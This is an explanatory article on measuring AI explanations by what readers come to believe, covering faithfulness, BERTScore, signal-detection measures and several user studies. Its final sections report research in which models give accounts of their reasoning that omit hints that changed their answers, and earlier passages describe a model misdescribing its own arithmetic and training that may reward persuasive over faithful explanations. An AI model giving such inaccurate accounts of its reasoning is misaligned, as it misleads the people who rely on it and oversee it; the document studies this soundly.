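# Measuring AI explanations by the beliefs readers form afterwards

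## Two things to measure: the text and the reader

An AI explanation, or rationale, is text or other material that an AI system gives to support an answer. It can be a paragraph of reasons, a set of highlighted words, a few similar cases, or a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers provide explanations to help people understand a system, learn from it, or decide when to rely on it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds and tests explanations, have never agreed on one way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Broadly, they can examine either the explanation itself or its effect on the people who read it.

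Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Rome or New York lies further north. The correct answer is Rome, by about one degree of latitude, but the chatbot answers New York. It explains that New York has much colder winters than Rome and that climates generally get colder with distance from the equator. A grader who scores this explanation as a piece of writing will find little wrong with it, since it is clear and relevant and both of its facts are true. But a reader without a map, who thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance that New York was right, puts the chance at 90% after reading it. The explanation has moved her away from the truth, and a better-written version might have moved her further.

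The grader's mark is a text-level metric, a score computed from the explanation, the model or a reference text without observing what any reader comes to believe or do. The change in the reader's belief is a reader outcome. Judging whether the belief improved requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which the experimenter has and the reader does not.

Text-level metrics are the usual choice, mostly because they are fast and inexpensive. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating AI-generated explanations, reports interviews with nine practitioners and academic researchers. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure explanation quality. Those in industry said these were almost always the default for open-ended text, because they need fast results and often can't get human annotation.

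### Plausibility and faithfulness

Discussions of what makes an explanation good focus mainly on two properties. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many papers for confusing the two. They argued that this was dangerous because a judge, for example, might read a convincing account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the actual basis of the prediction.

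A small piece of arithmetic shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that fixed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That is a perfectly good way to add, and few readers would doubt it, but it does not match the computation the researchers saw. (The tracing is itself incomplete. Even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.)

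*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes an invented medical case in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which sound right to the physician. The prediction actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment. If the model had given that as its reason, the explanation would have been faithful but highly implausible. It would also have been far more useful, because the physician would have rejected the prediction. Faithful explanations are not always the useful ones, though. The paper also describes a student who asks for the value of 5!. An accurate account of how the model reached 120, which might be plain memorisation, would teach the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would show how to work it out.

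Plausibility and faithfulness don't have much to do with whether the answer is true. The chatbot in the example about Rome may really have inferred a high latitude from cold winters. Its explanation would then be both plausible and faithful, and the reader would still be wrong. An unfaithful explanation can also help readers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have no connection with how the model decides. Readers would still judge the answers better with them, because they would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that good performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. By the same reasoning, a high faithfulness score is no evidence that users will judge answers well.

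Researchers also cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on indirect tests, such as checking whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Text scores, ratings and outcomes

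Measures of explanation quality fall into three kinds, according to what the researcher records.

Text-level metrics need no reader. Some, such as BERTScore, measure how similar an explanation is to one that a person wrote. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that this is often impossible in explainable AI, because such reference explanations rarely exist. Other metrics measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, or how closely the text follows statistical regularities of human language such as Zipf's law, which relates a word's frequency to its rank. Plausibility is often measured from the text too. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers who do not simply ask people commonly measure it by how closely the words a model highlights resemble those that human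 annotators chose.

Ratings of satisfaction, trust or helpfulness come from readers, but they measure only impressions. Text scores do not predict even these impressions well, at least for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model's output to change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the standard automatic metrics matched people's ratings only weakly, and that combining several metrics did not reliably help.

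Outcomes are what readers believe, predict or decide after seeing the explanation, compared with what they would have believed, predicted or decided without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of giving it to human decision-makers. Estimating that effect requires a comparison group who see only the AI's answer.

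People's ratings of explanations can differ sharply from how much the explanations help them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the best age after each attempt. A third also read useful explanations, a third read empty ones with no new information, and a third read none. (The researchers wrote the explanations, so the experiment tested no AI model.) In a second round, without help, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than people who had read empty ones, who did no better than people who had read none. Yet the two groups that had read explanations reported being equally satisfied. The advantage of useful explanations over no explanation was statistically significant for the bonus payments people earned,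 but not quite for their average error.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found something similar with a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals in photographs and was right 75% of the time. Participants could see the photographs too. When they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, they preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught more of its errors with explanations that showed similar meals. In a separate experiment, 183 people only had to predict the AI's decisions, and they preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. So the choice of task, as well as measure, can change which explanation appears better.

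An older scheme, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, as when doctors diagnose patients with the system's help. In human-grounded evaluation, people, possibly laypeople, do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from its explanation or picking the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property as a stand-in, such as how few features a model relies on. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. Their levels do not exactly match the division into text scores, ratings and outcomes. For example, a test in which people pick the better of two explanations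 is human-grounded but measures only their preference.

Testing on people carries its own risk, which Herman (2017) raised early in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Users tend to trust a model that fits their expectations. If those expectations are mistaken, a developer who keeps whatever users respond to will end up with explanations that reflect the same mistakes. The risk is greatest with ratings and smaller when the experimenter checks readers' answers against the ground truth, because a reader whose misconception the explanation has confirmed will answer wrongly and score lower.

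### The formulas

In most experiments on reader outcomes, a reader sees an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and accepts or rejects it. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *H* the share of right answers that readers accept, and *F* the share of wrong answers that readers accept. For the last formula below, let *r* be the reader's stated probability that an answer is right, and let *o* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

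- Decision accuracy = *aH* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*)
- Overreliance rate = *F*
- False trust = (1 − *a*)*F* ÷ [*aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*]
- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Acceptance bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]
- Brier score = the average of (*r* − *o*)² over all answers

Decision accuracy is the share of cases in which a reader accepts a right answer from the AI or rejects a wrong one. The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that readers accept.

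*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the reader judged it correct. It is easy to confuse with overreliance, which is the chance that the reader accepts an answer, given that it is wrong. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the AI is right half the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 90% and of wrong answers from 40% to 50%. Overreliance rises by ten points, but false trust falls from 40% to about 36% because the reader now accepts many more right answers.

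Discrimination and acceptance bias come from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology concerned with picking out a signal from background noise. In its model, each answer gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right, represented as a point on a line. Right answers tend to land higher on the line than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, each forming a bell curve of the same width. The reader sets a threshold and accepts any answer that lands above it. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When it is zero, the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* means the reader is generally ready to accept answers, and a positive *c* means the reader is generally reluctant to. The function *z* converts a proportion into the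 matching number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to human oversight of AI, treating oversight as the detection of inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Studies that ask readers for a probability instead of a yes or no can use the Brier score, where lower is better. A reader who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score of the reader in the Rome example got much worse, rising from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.9² = 0.81. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If someone believes an answer has a chance *q* of being right and reports *r*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which is smallest exactly when *r* = *q*. Plain distance from the truth, |*r* − *o*|, lacks this property,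 because a person who is 70% sure does best by claiming to be 100% sure. Guo and colleagues therefore call for proper scoring rules in studies of how explanations affect beliefs, since other rules give people a reason to misreport what they believe.

### A worked example

Suppose readers who see only an AI's answers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Readers who also see an explanation accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

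| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*, overreliance) | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 76% | 82% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 70% | 62.5% |
| False trust if the AI is right 80% of the time | 11% | 16% |
| False trust if the AI is right 50% of the time | 33% | 42% |
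| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Acceptance bias (*c*) | −0.29 | −1.08 |

If the AI is right 80% of the time, readers' accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76% without the explanation and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% with it. A researcher who ran only this study would report that the explanation helps. If the AI is right half the time, readers with the same acceptance rates go from 70% to 62.5%, and the researcher would report that the explanation does harm. The explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 30, so it improves accuracy only when right answers are more than twice as common as wrong ones, which happens when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

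The last two rows of the table show why. Discrimination has hardly changed, while the readiness to accept has grown a great deal. In terms of the picture above, the curves have stayed where they were and the threshold has slid down. That is what it means for an explanation to persuade: people accept more answers, right and wrong alike. An explanation informs when it makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that *d′* goes up. Plenty of explanations presumably do some of each. (Herman's contrast between "descriptive" and "persuasive" explanations is a different one. Descriptive there means as close as possible to the model, whether or not the model is right about the world.)

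The explanations added little to what readers could have achieved without them. With the more accurate AI, a reader who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%. A reader with the original *d′* of 1.09 who only lowered their threshold for accepting an answer to the best level for an AI that is right 80% of the time would score 82%. In principle, telling readers the AI's track record in one sentence could have helped them as much as all the explanations did.

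The claim that discrimination stayed the same depends on the assumption of two equal bell curves. The difference between *H* and *F*, a cruder index, falls from 40 points to 25, so by that measure the readers got worse at telling right from wrong. They did not get appreciably better on either index.

Asking for probabilities does not remove the problem, because the average Brier score can change without the reader learning which answers to believe. A reader might give every answer a 60% chance of being right, then raise every estimate to 80% after reading explanations. The score would improve from 0.20 to 0.16 if the AI were right 80% of the time, but worsen from 0.26 to 0.34 if it were right half the time.

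Readiness to accept an AI's advice is not always a fault. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, showed formally that accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person, and can reduce it when the AI is worse. They then applied the formulas for *d′* and *c* to ten datasets from earlier experiments, covering 1,229 people and more than 41,000 judgements of, for example, skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. Participants had the case in front of them, and most of the AI systems were purpose-built classifiers; the one chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5. Unlike in the worked example, the bias was mostly towards rejecting advice. People who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, though they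 are not directly comparable with the table, which counts all answers and not just initial disagreements. For spotting fake hotel reviews, where the classifier was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, participants would have done better by accepting its advice more often. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions with explanations, involving 1,423 people, and found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or greater readiness to accept.

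The AI's accuracy in an experiment therefore affects the results. Palod and colleagues showed each of their 125 participants four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, on exam problems meant to be too hard for them to check. They included this many wrong answers because with a nearly perfect AI, false trust would be rare and every explanation would look fine. This makes failures visible, but the resulting accuracy figures describe an AI that is wrong half the time and would be different for one that is seldom wrong. If a study reports *H* and *F* separately, anyone can recalculate these figures for another *a*, provided readers would behave the same way with a more reliable system. They may well not if they notice how reliable it is.

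### When the reader is the only check

In many settings, people eventually find out that they accepted a wrong answer, for example when a biopsy result comes back or a program crashes. This may not happen in scalable oversight, which covers methods for people or weaker models to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The supervisors cannot work out the right answer on their own. They have only the system's answer, whatever it offers in support, and perhaps another system's objections. If their verdict is the only check, nobody can compute *F*, because nobody knows which of the accepted answers were wrong.

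The verdict can also become the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they approve of more likely. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this optimises for plausibility, since evaluators reward what seems coherent to them, and that it may work against faithfulness. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the worked example shows how it could happen. The share of answers that readers accept is *aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*. With the AI that is right half the time, the explanation raises this share from 60% to 82.5%, while the readers' accuracy drops by 7.5 points. If training rewarded acceptances, it would count this as a large improvement and reinforce that style of explanation. An explanation that led readers to reject more wrong answers would lower the count.

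Researchers can study the problem before it becomes serious by using questions whose answers they know but their participants do not, such as hard exam problems or facts about a text that only the AI has read. They can then measure both *H* and *F*, and test whether a given form of explanation, questioning or debate widens the gap between them or raises both.

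## Do text scores predict what readers learn?

Text-level metrics could replace experiments on readers if the explanations that scored best also taught readers the most. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a language model's rationale, and answered the question again. The researchers found almost no link between the change in people's answers and either the rationale's similarity to a human-written one or whether the model had answered correctly, both of which are easy to compute.

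### Similarity to a reference text

The similarity score was BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced to evaluate machine translation and image captions. Older metrics mostly count the words and phrases that two texts share, so they handle paraphrases badly. For example, given the reference "people like foreign cars", two of these metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

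BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Each token's score is its similarity to the closest match in the other text.

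- Recall *R* = the average of these best matches over the tokens of the reference
- Precision *P* = the average of these best matches over the tokens of the explanation
- *F1* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the three tokens of a reference have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the four tokens of an explanation have best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Recall is 0.8, precision is 0.65, and *F1* is about 0.72. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, (score − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but does not change which text ranks higher.

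BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. But while a translation should mean the same as its reference, an explanation need not, because one answer can have several good explanations that share little wording. A bad explanation can also share a lot of wording with a good one. In the Rome example, a human reference might read: "Rome has milder winters than New York but lies about one degree further north." The chatbot's explanation also concerns the two cities, their winters and their latitudes, so it would match much of the reference and still lead the reader to choose the wrong city.

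### Before and after reading

Joshi and colleagues used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several unstated steps, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. They also used multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA. The rationales came from an early version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and two sizes of T5, a 2019 model. All three are far weaker than today's models and answered only 57% to 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly. Eighty crowdworkers took part. Five answered each question, and the study used the majority answer. They saw the rationale but not the model's answer, and were given nothing to check the rationale against.

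The researchers called a rationale *useful* if the majority of readers was wrong before reading it and right afterwards. They called it *not useful* if the majority was wrong afterwards, and *unsure* if the majority was right both times. About 18% of rationales were useful on StrategyQA and 15% on OpenBookQA. The table gives the StrategyQA results by model. Its last column adds the useful and unsure shares to show how often the majority was right after reading.

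| Source of rationales | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Readers right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 64.8% |
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 55.9% |

T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models, but its readers got the fewest answers right, so choosing by accuracy would have meant choosing the model with the least helpful explanations.

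Joshi and colleagues used the correlation ratio to measure the link between BERTScore and usefulness. The ratio is 0 if useful, not useful and unsure rationales have the same average BERTScore, and 1 if the category completely determines the score. It was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OpenBookQA, so the category accounted for 0.2% to 0.3% of the variation in BERTScore (the square of the ratio).

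The link with the model's accuracy was measured with Theil's *U*, the share of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears once the other is known. *U* was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA, and it reached 0.111 for GPT-3 on StrategyQA. The link was weak rather than absent, because *U* tends to be small even when two variables are related. For example, two evenly split yes-or-no variables that agree 61% of the time also have a *U* of about 0.035.

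Noise in the data probably hid part of any real relationship. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.18 before they read a StrategyQA rationale and between 0.24 and 0.47 afterwards, depending on the model. A category based on five people who disagree this much is an unreliable target for any metric.

### Which properties helped, and the GEN-U score

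Other workers rated the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties: grammar, factual validity, coherence, conciseness, and whether the rationale gave away the model's answer, added new information, supported the model's answer, and distinguished that answer from the alternative. Joshi and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict whether a reader would be right after reading the rationale, controlling for whether the reader had been right before.

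No single property made much difference. Converted from log odds, the regression's estimate of a reader's chance of being right was 37% with a concise rationale and 33% with a wordy one. The figures for factual validity were almost the same. New information on its own was associated with slightly worse answers, although it appeared in several of the most promising pairs of properties. The pair with the largest estimated benefit was good grammar and giving away the answer, though giving away the answer explains little. For this and the other leading pairs, the uncertainty was larger than the estimate itself. With a rationale that had every property except coherence and support for the model's answer, the chance of being right was about 53%. Support for the model's answer did not help, which is unsurprising because the answer was often wrong.

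These ratings also require people, so they would not save much work. Joshi and colleagues looked for an automatic substitute based on another result. They had GPT-3 write new questions related to each original one, which people then checked. Some were rephrasings, some reversed the answer, and some called for similar reasoning. For example, one original question was whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and a new one was whether it is bigger than Disneyland. The rationale gave their areas as 68 and 85 acres. Rationales that had been useful on the original question also helped people answer the new ones.

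The GEN-U score replaces these people with two small T5 models. One answers the new questions without the rationale and the other answers them with it. Each question scores −1 if the model with the rationale is wrong, 0 if both models are right, and 1 if only the model with the rationale is right. A rationale's GEN-U is the most common score across its new questions. GEN-U had a Theil's *U* of 0.227 with human usefulness, compared with 0.035 for the model's accuracy. Both figures use the same noisy human data, so noise alone cannot explain why accuracy did so badly. In the idealised case of two evenly split yes-or-no variables, 0.227 would correspond to about 77% agreement.

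When Joshi and colleagues trained T5-Large with GEN-U as a reward, its rationales improved little. The share that were useful rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. On a test set of 458 questions, that is about nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer that were not useful. Differences this small could be due to chance. The model's own accuracy dropped by two points, and its rationales were still less useful than those of GPT-3, which had not been trained on GEN-U.

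### What "useful" leaves out

The low figures of 18% and 15% depend heavily on the definition of "useful". The "not useful" category combines readers who were wrong both before and after seeing the rationale with readers who were misled, meaning they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The overall change in accuracy is the useful share minus the misled share, but the published categories do not separate out the misled share. On StrategyQA it could be anything from 0% to 35%, so the rationales might have raised accuracy by 18 percentage points or lowered it by 17. Rationales in the "not useful" category often lowered people's accuracy on the related questions, which suggests that at least some readers were misled.

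The definition also doesn't separate the effect of a rationale from the effect of answering twice. Someone who guessed at random both times on a yes-or-no question would produce a "useful" result 25% of the time. People don't usually make a fresh guess a minute later, but some will change their minds without help. Measuring how many would have required a comparison group that answered twice with no rationale in between.

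The "unsure" label includes some rationales that helped. A reader who gave the right answer with 55% confidence and then became 95% confident has learned something, and her Brier score falls from 0.20 to almost zero. The definition still labels the rationale "unsure" because her answer did not change. The majority vote also misses some improvements. A rationale that takes a group from two right answers out of five to three counts as useful, but one that takes it from three to five does not.

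A rationale can also be useful without being true. The one about Al Capone dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and still led readers to the correct "yes". Readers who believed it got the right answer but learned a false date, and an experiment that records only answers will count that as a success. A finer measure of what people learned might therefore relate differently to BERTScore, but there is no particular reason to expect BERTScore to predict it any better, since the score measures neither a rationale's truth nor its effect on readers.

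### Better-written explanations

GPT-3 and T5 often wrote poor rationales, so better writing might solve the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) wrote for forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A separate program made the forecasts, and a method called SHAP divided each one into contributions from inputs such as the previous weeks' consumption. In an earlier study, language models had rated explanations of this kind between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

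The readers in the new study were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that had written the explanations. They made 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks in the tasks. They always received the forecast and the raw inputs, and in the main comparisons they also received the SHAP values, so the explanations mostly repeated information they already had.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
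|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes if inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate errors after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise sound inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations. In the second experiment, readers did about as well with explanations from a different week, at 45.8%.

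For the last two rows, the researchers altered the past consumption data to be too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then reran the forecasts. The explanations described the resulting SHAP values accurately but didn't mention that the inputs made no sense, and readers' detection rate halved. If calling a forecast reliable counts as accepting it, *d′* stayed at about 1.1 while *c* fell from −1.1 to −1.6. The explanations therefore made readers more willing to approve both good and bad forecasts, but barely affected their ability to tell them apart.

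Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the mere presence of an explanation inflates confidence, but their evidence for this is weaker. In one experiment, adding the explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence. In another, genuine explanations raised it, but the effect of mismatched ones was just short of statistical significance.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would do worse, because fluent writing sways them easily. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) suggests the opposite for at least one kind of task, rating how plausible answers to commonsense questions are. It collected 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings, with and without rationales for or against the answers. Rationales shifted both sets of ratings, but they shifted the models' ratings more. A language model used in place of a human reader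 may therefore exaggerate how much an explanation persuades people.

### Empty explanations and human ratings

Evidence from people comes from studies of placebic explanations, which are empty explanations like those in the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would put up with a small inconvenience even when they heard an uninformative reason for it. In the Social Security experiment, when the best age to start drawing the pension was 70, one placebic explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The useful version was that the person would live a long time and so should file later to get larger monthly payments.

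Both texts are grammatical, relevant and true, but only the useful one contains a rule that readers can apply to the next case. Average errors in the final test were 2.5 years with useful explanations, 3.1 with placebic ones and 2.9 with none. Participants' ratings of how well the practice had prepared them were more closely related to their own test errors than to the type of explanation they had read, and those who did well were satisfied with the practice whichever type they had read.

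*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* found that standard metrics matched people's ratings only weakly, and that the match varied by topic. Its 167 participants rated 85 explanations of a classifier's decisions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one of the seven metrics, the trust score, correlated significantly with the overall rating, at 0.31. It compares how close the altered case is to examples of its new class and to examples of other classes. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, some correlated positively for obesity, and none correlated significantly for heart disease. With only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a metric would need a strong relationship with ratings to replace human raters.

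Even a metric that predicted preferences perfectly might select the wrong explanations. *Graphionale* (2026) compared written rationales with diagrams of the same reasoning and found that users preferred one format but made better-calibrated decisions with the other.

Ratings and results sometimes agree. In an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people answered 72.5% correctly with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone. The model was right 60% of the time. Its explanations helped people accept its right answers and recover from its wrong ones, and participants' ratings matched these results. LSAT questions contain everything needed to solve them, so readers could check the reasoning. With explanations from experts, people scored only 55.5%. Similarity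 metrics normally use expert explanations as their reference, but making the model's explanations more like the experts' would not obviously have improved them.

### Checking an explanation against the evidence

The best evidence in favour of automatic scores comes from a metric that uses no reference text. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied models that answer questions about images the user cannot see, such as when a blind person asks a chatbot about a photograph. The paper's metric has two parts.

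Visual Fidelity measures whether the explanation describes the image correctly. One language model turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions, and a second model answers them using the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A program hides the answer words in the explanation, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each possible answer. The score is the estimate for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the estimates for all possible answers.

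In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon. Its explanation mentioned a clock without giving the time and claimed that the shadows showed the sun was at its peak. Three existing metrics, which did not use the image, scored this explanation between 0.88 and 1.00. Visual Fidelity was 0.50 because some of the details were wrong. Contrastiveness was 0.57 because the explanation supported "afternoon", the correct answer, almost as well. Multiplying the two gives about 0.29.

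BERTScore measures whether an explanation resembles an already approved text. The product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness estimates how likely the answer is to be right, using evidence the reader does not have. It also needs no human-written explanation, so it can be used on new questions.

He and colleagues then tested whether people could use it. The images came from the A-OKVQA set, and the answers and explanations came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small 2023 model. Half of the 100 answers were wrong. The 30 participants in each condition judged whether the answers were right without seeing the images. Some saw only the explanation, some also saw the product score, and some saw a random number presented as the AI's confidence. The figures below follow from the published results, with "unsure" responses counted as not accepting the answer.

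| | Explanation only | With random number | With product score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 78.7% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*, overreliance) | 60.7% | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| False trust | 44% | 42% | 36% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Acceptance bias (*c*) | −0.53 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

The random number, which served as a control, reduced overreliance by ten points, about two thirds as much as the real score, by making people more cautious. Reporting only overreliance would therefore have made a meaningless number look fairly effective. But the random number also led people to accept fewer right answers and did not improve discrimination, whereas the real score roughly doubled *d′*. Among participants who gave a definite verdict, accuracy rose from 59% to 70% with the real score and was 60% with the random number.

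Users tended to make better decisions when scores were better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often the answers were right. He and colleagues report that calibration error explained about 60% of the differences in users' accuracy, though this comparison included only four kinds of score. People did about as well when a score was labeled as a general confidence level as when the same number was labeled as a measure of the explanation's quality. They seem to have used it to estimate how likely the answer was to be right, so the experiment is not strong evidence that they read the explanations more critically.

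The benefit also depends on the checker. The default checker was GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one that wrote the explanations, and it could see the image. Smaller checkers gave broadly comparable results on average, but they could see the image too. Some explanations of wrong answers still score well. *ExCritique* reports a case in which a model wrongly judged two solutions to be equally concentrated, and its explanation scored 0.75 for Visual Fidelity and a perfect 1.00 for Contrastiveness. A user who trusted those scores would have had more reason to believe the wrong answer than without them.

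## Predicting a model's other answers from its explanation

An explanation can also teach readers about the model rather than the world. Someone who learns that the chatbot in the Rome example judges latitude by winter temperature knows nothing new about geography, but can now guess how it will answer the same question about other cities. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model needs this kind of knowledge to predict how the model will diagnose its patients. Researchers test whether an explanation provides it either by checking the explanation against the model's behaviour, with no reader involved, or by asking readers to predict what the model will do.

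### Testing faithfulness without readers

The usual test of faithfulness makes a change to the input that alters the answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions that change. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a common version. A researcher asks a model a two-choice question twice, once alone and once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B only when the cue is there, the cue probably caused the change. An explanation that then discusses only the merits of B is unfaithful.

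The test must also cover cases where the cue made no difference, since otherwise a model could pass by attributing every answer to the professor. Hase and Potts have a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the cue mattered. Their score is √[*T* × (1 − *A*)], where *T* is the share of influenced answers that the second model detects and *A* is its false alarm rate. If the reasoning always attributes the answer to the cue, *T* and *A* are both 1 and the score is zero.

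Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased models with suggested answers and with worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the bias. Reasoning models did better, though not reliably. Young cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young also tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, on 498 exam questions and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

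A keyword search of the same outputs found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Final answers may also leave it out because they are much shorter. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

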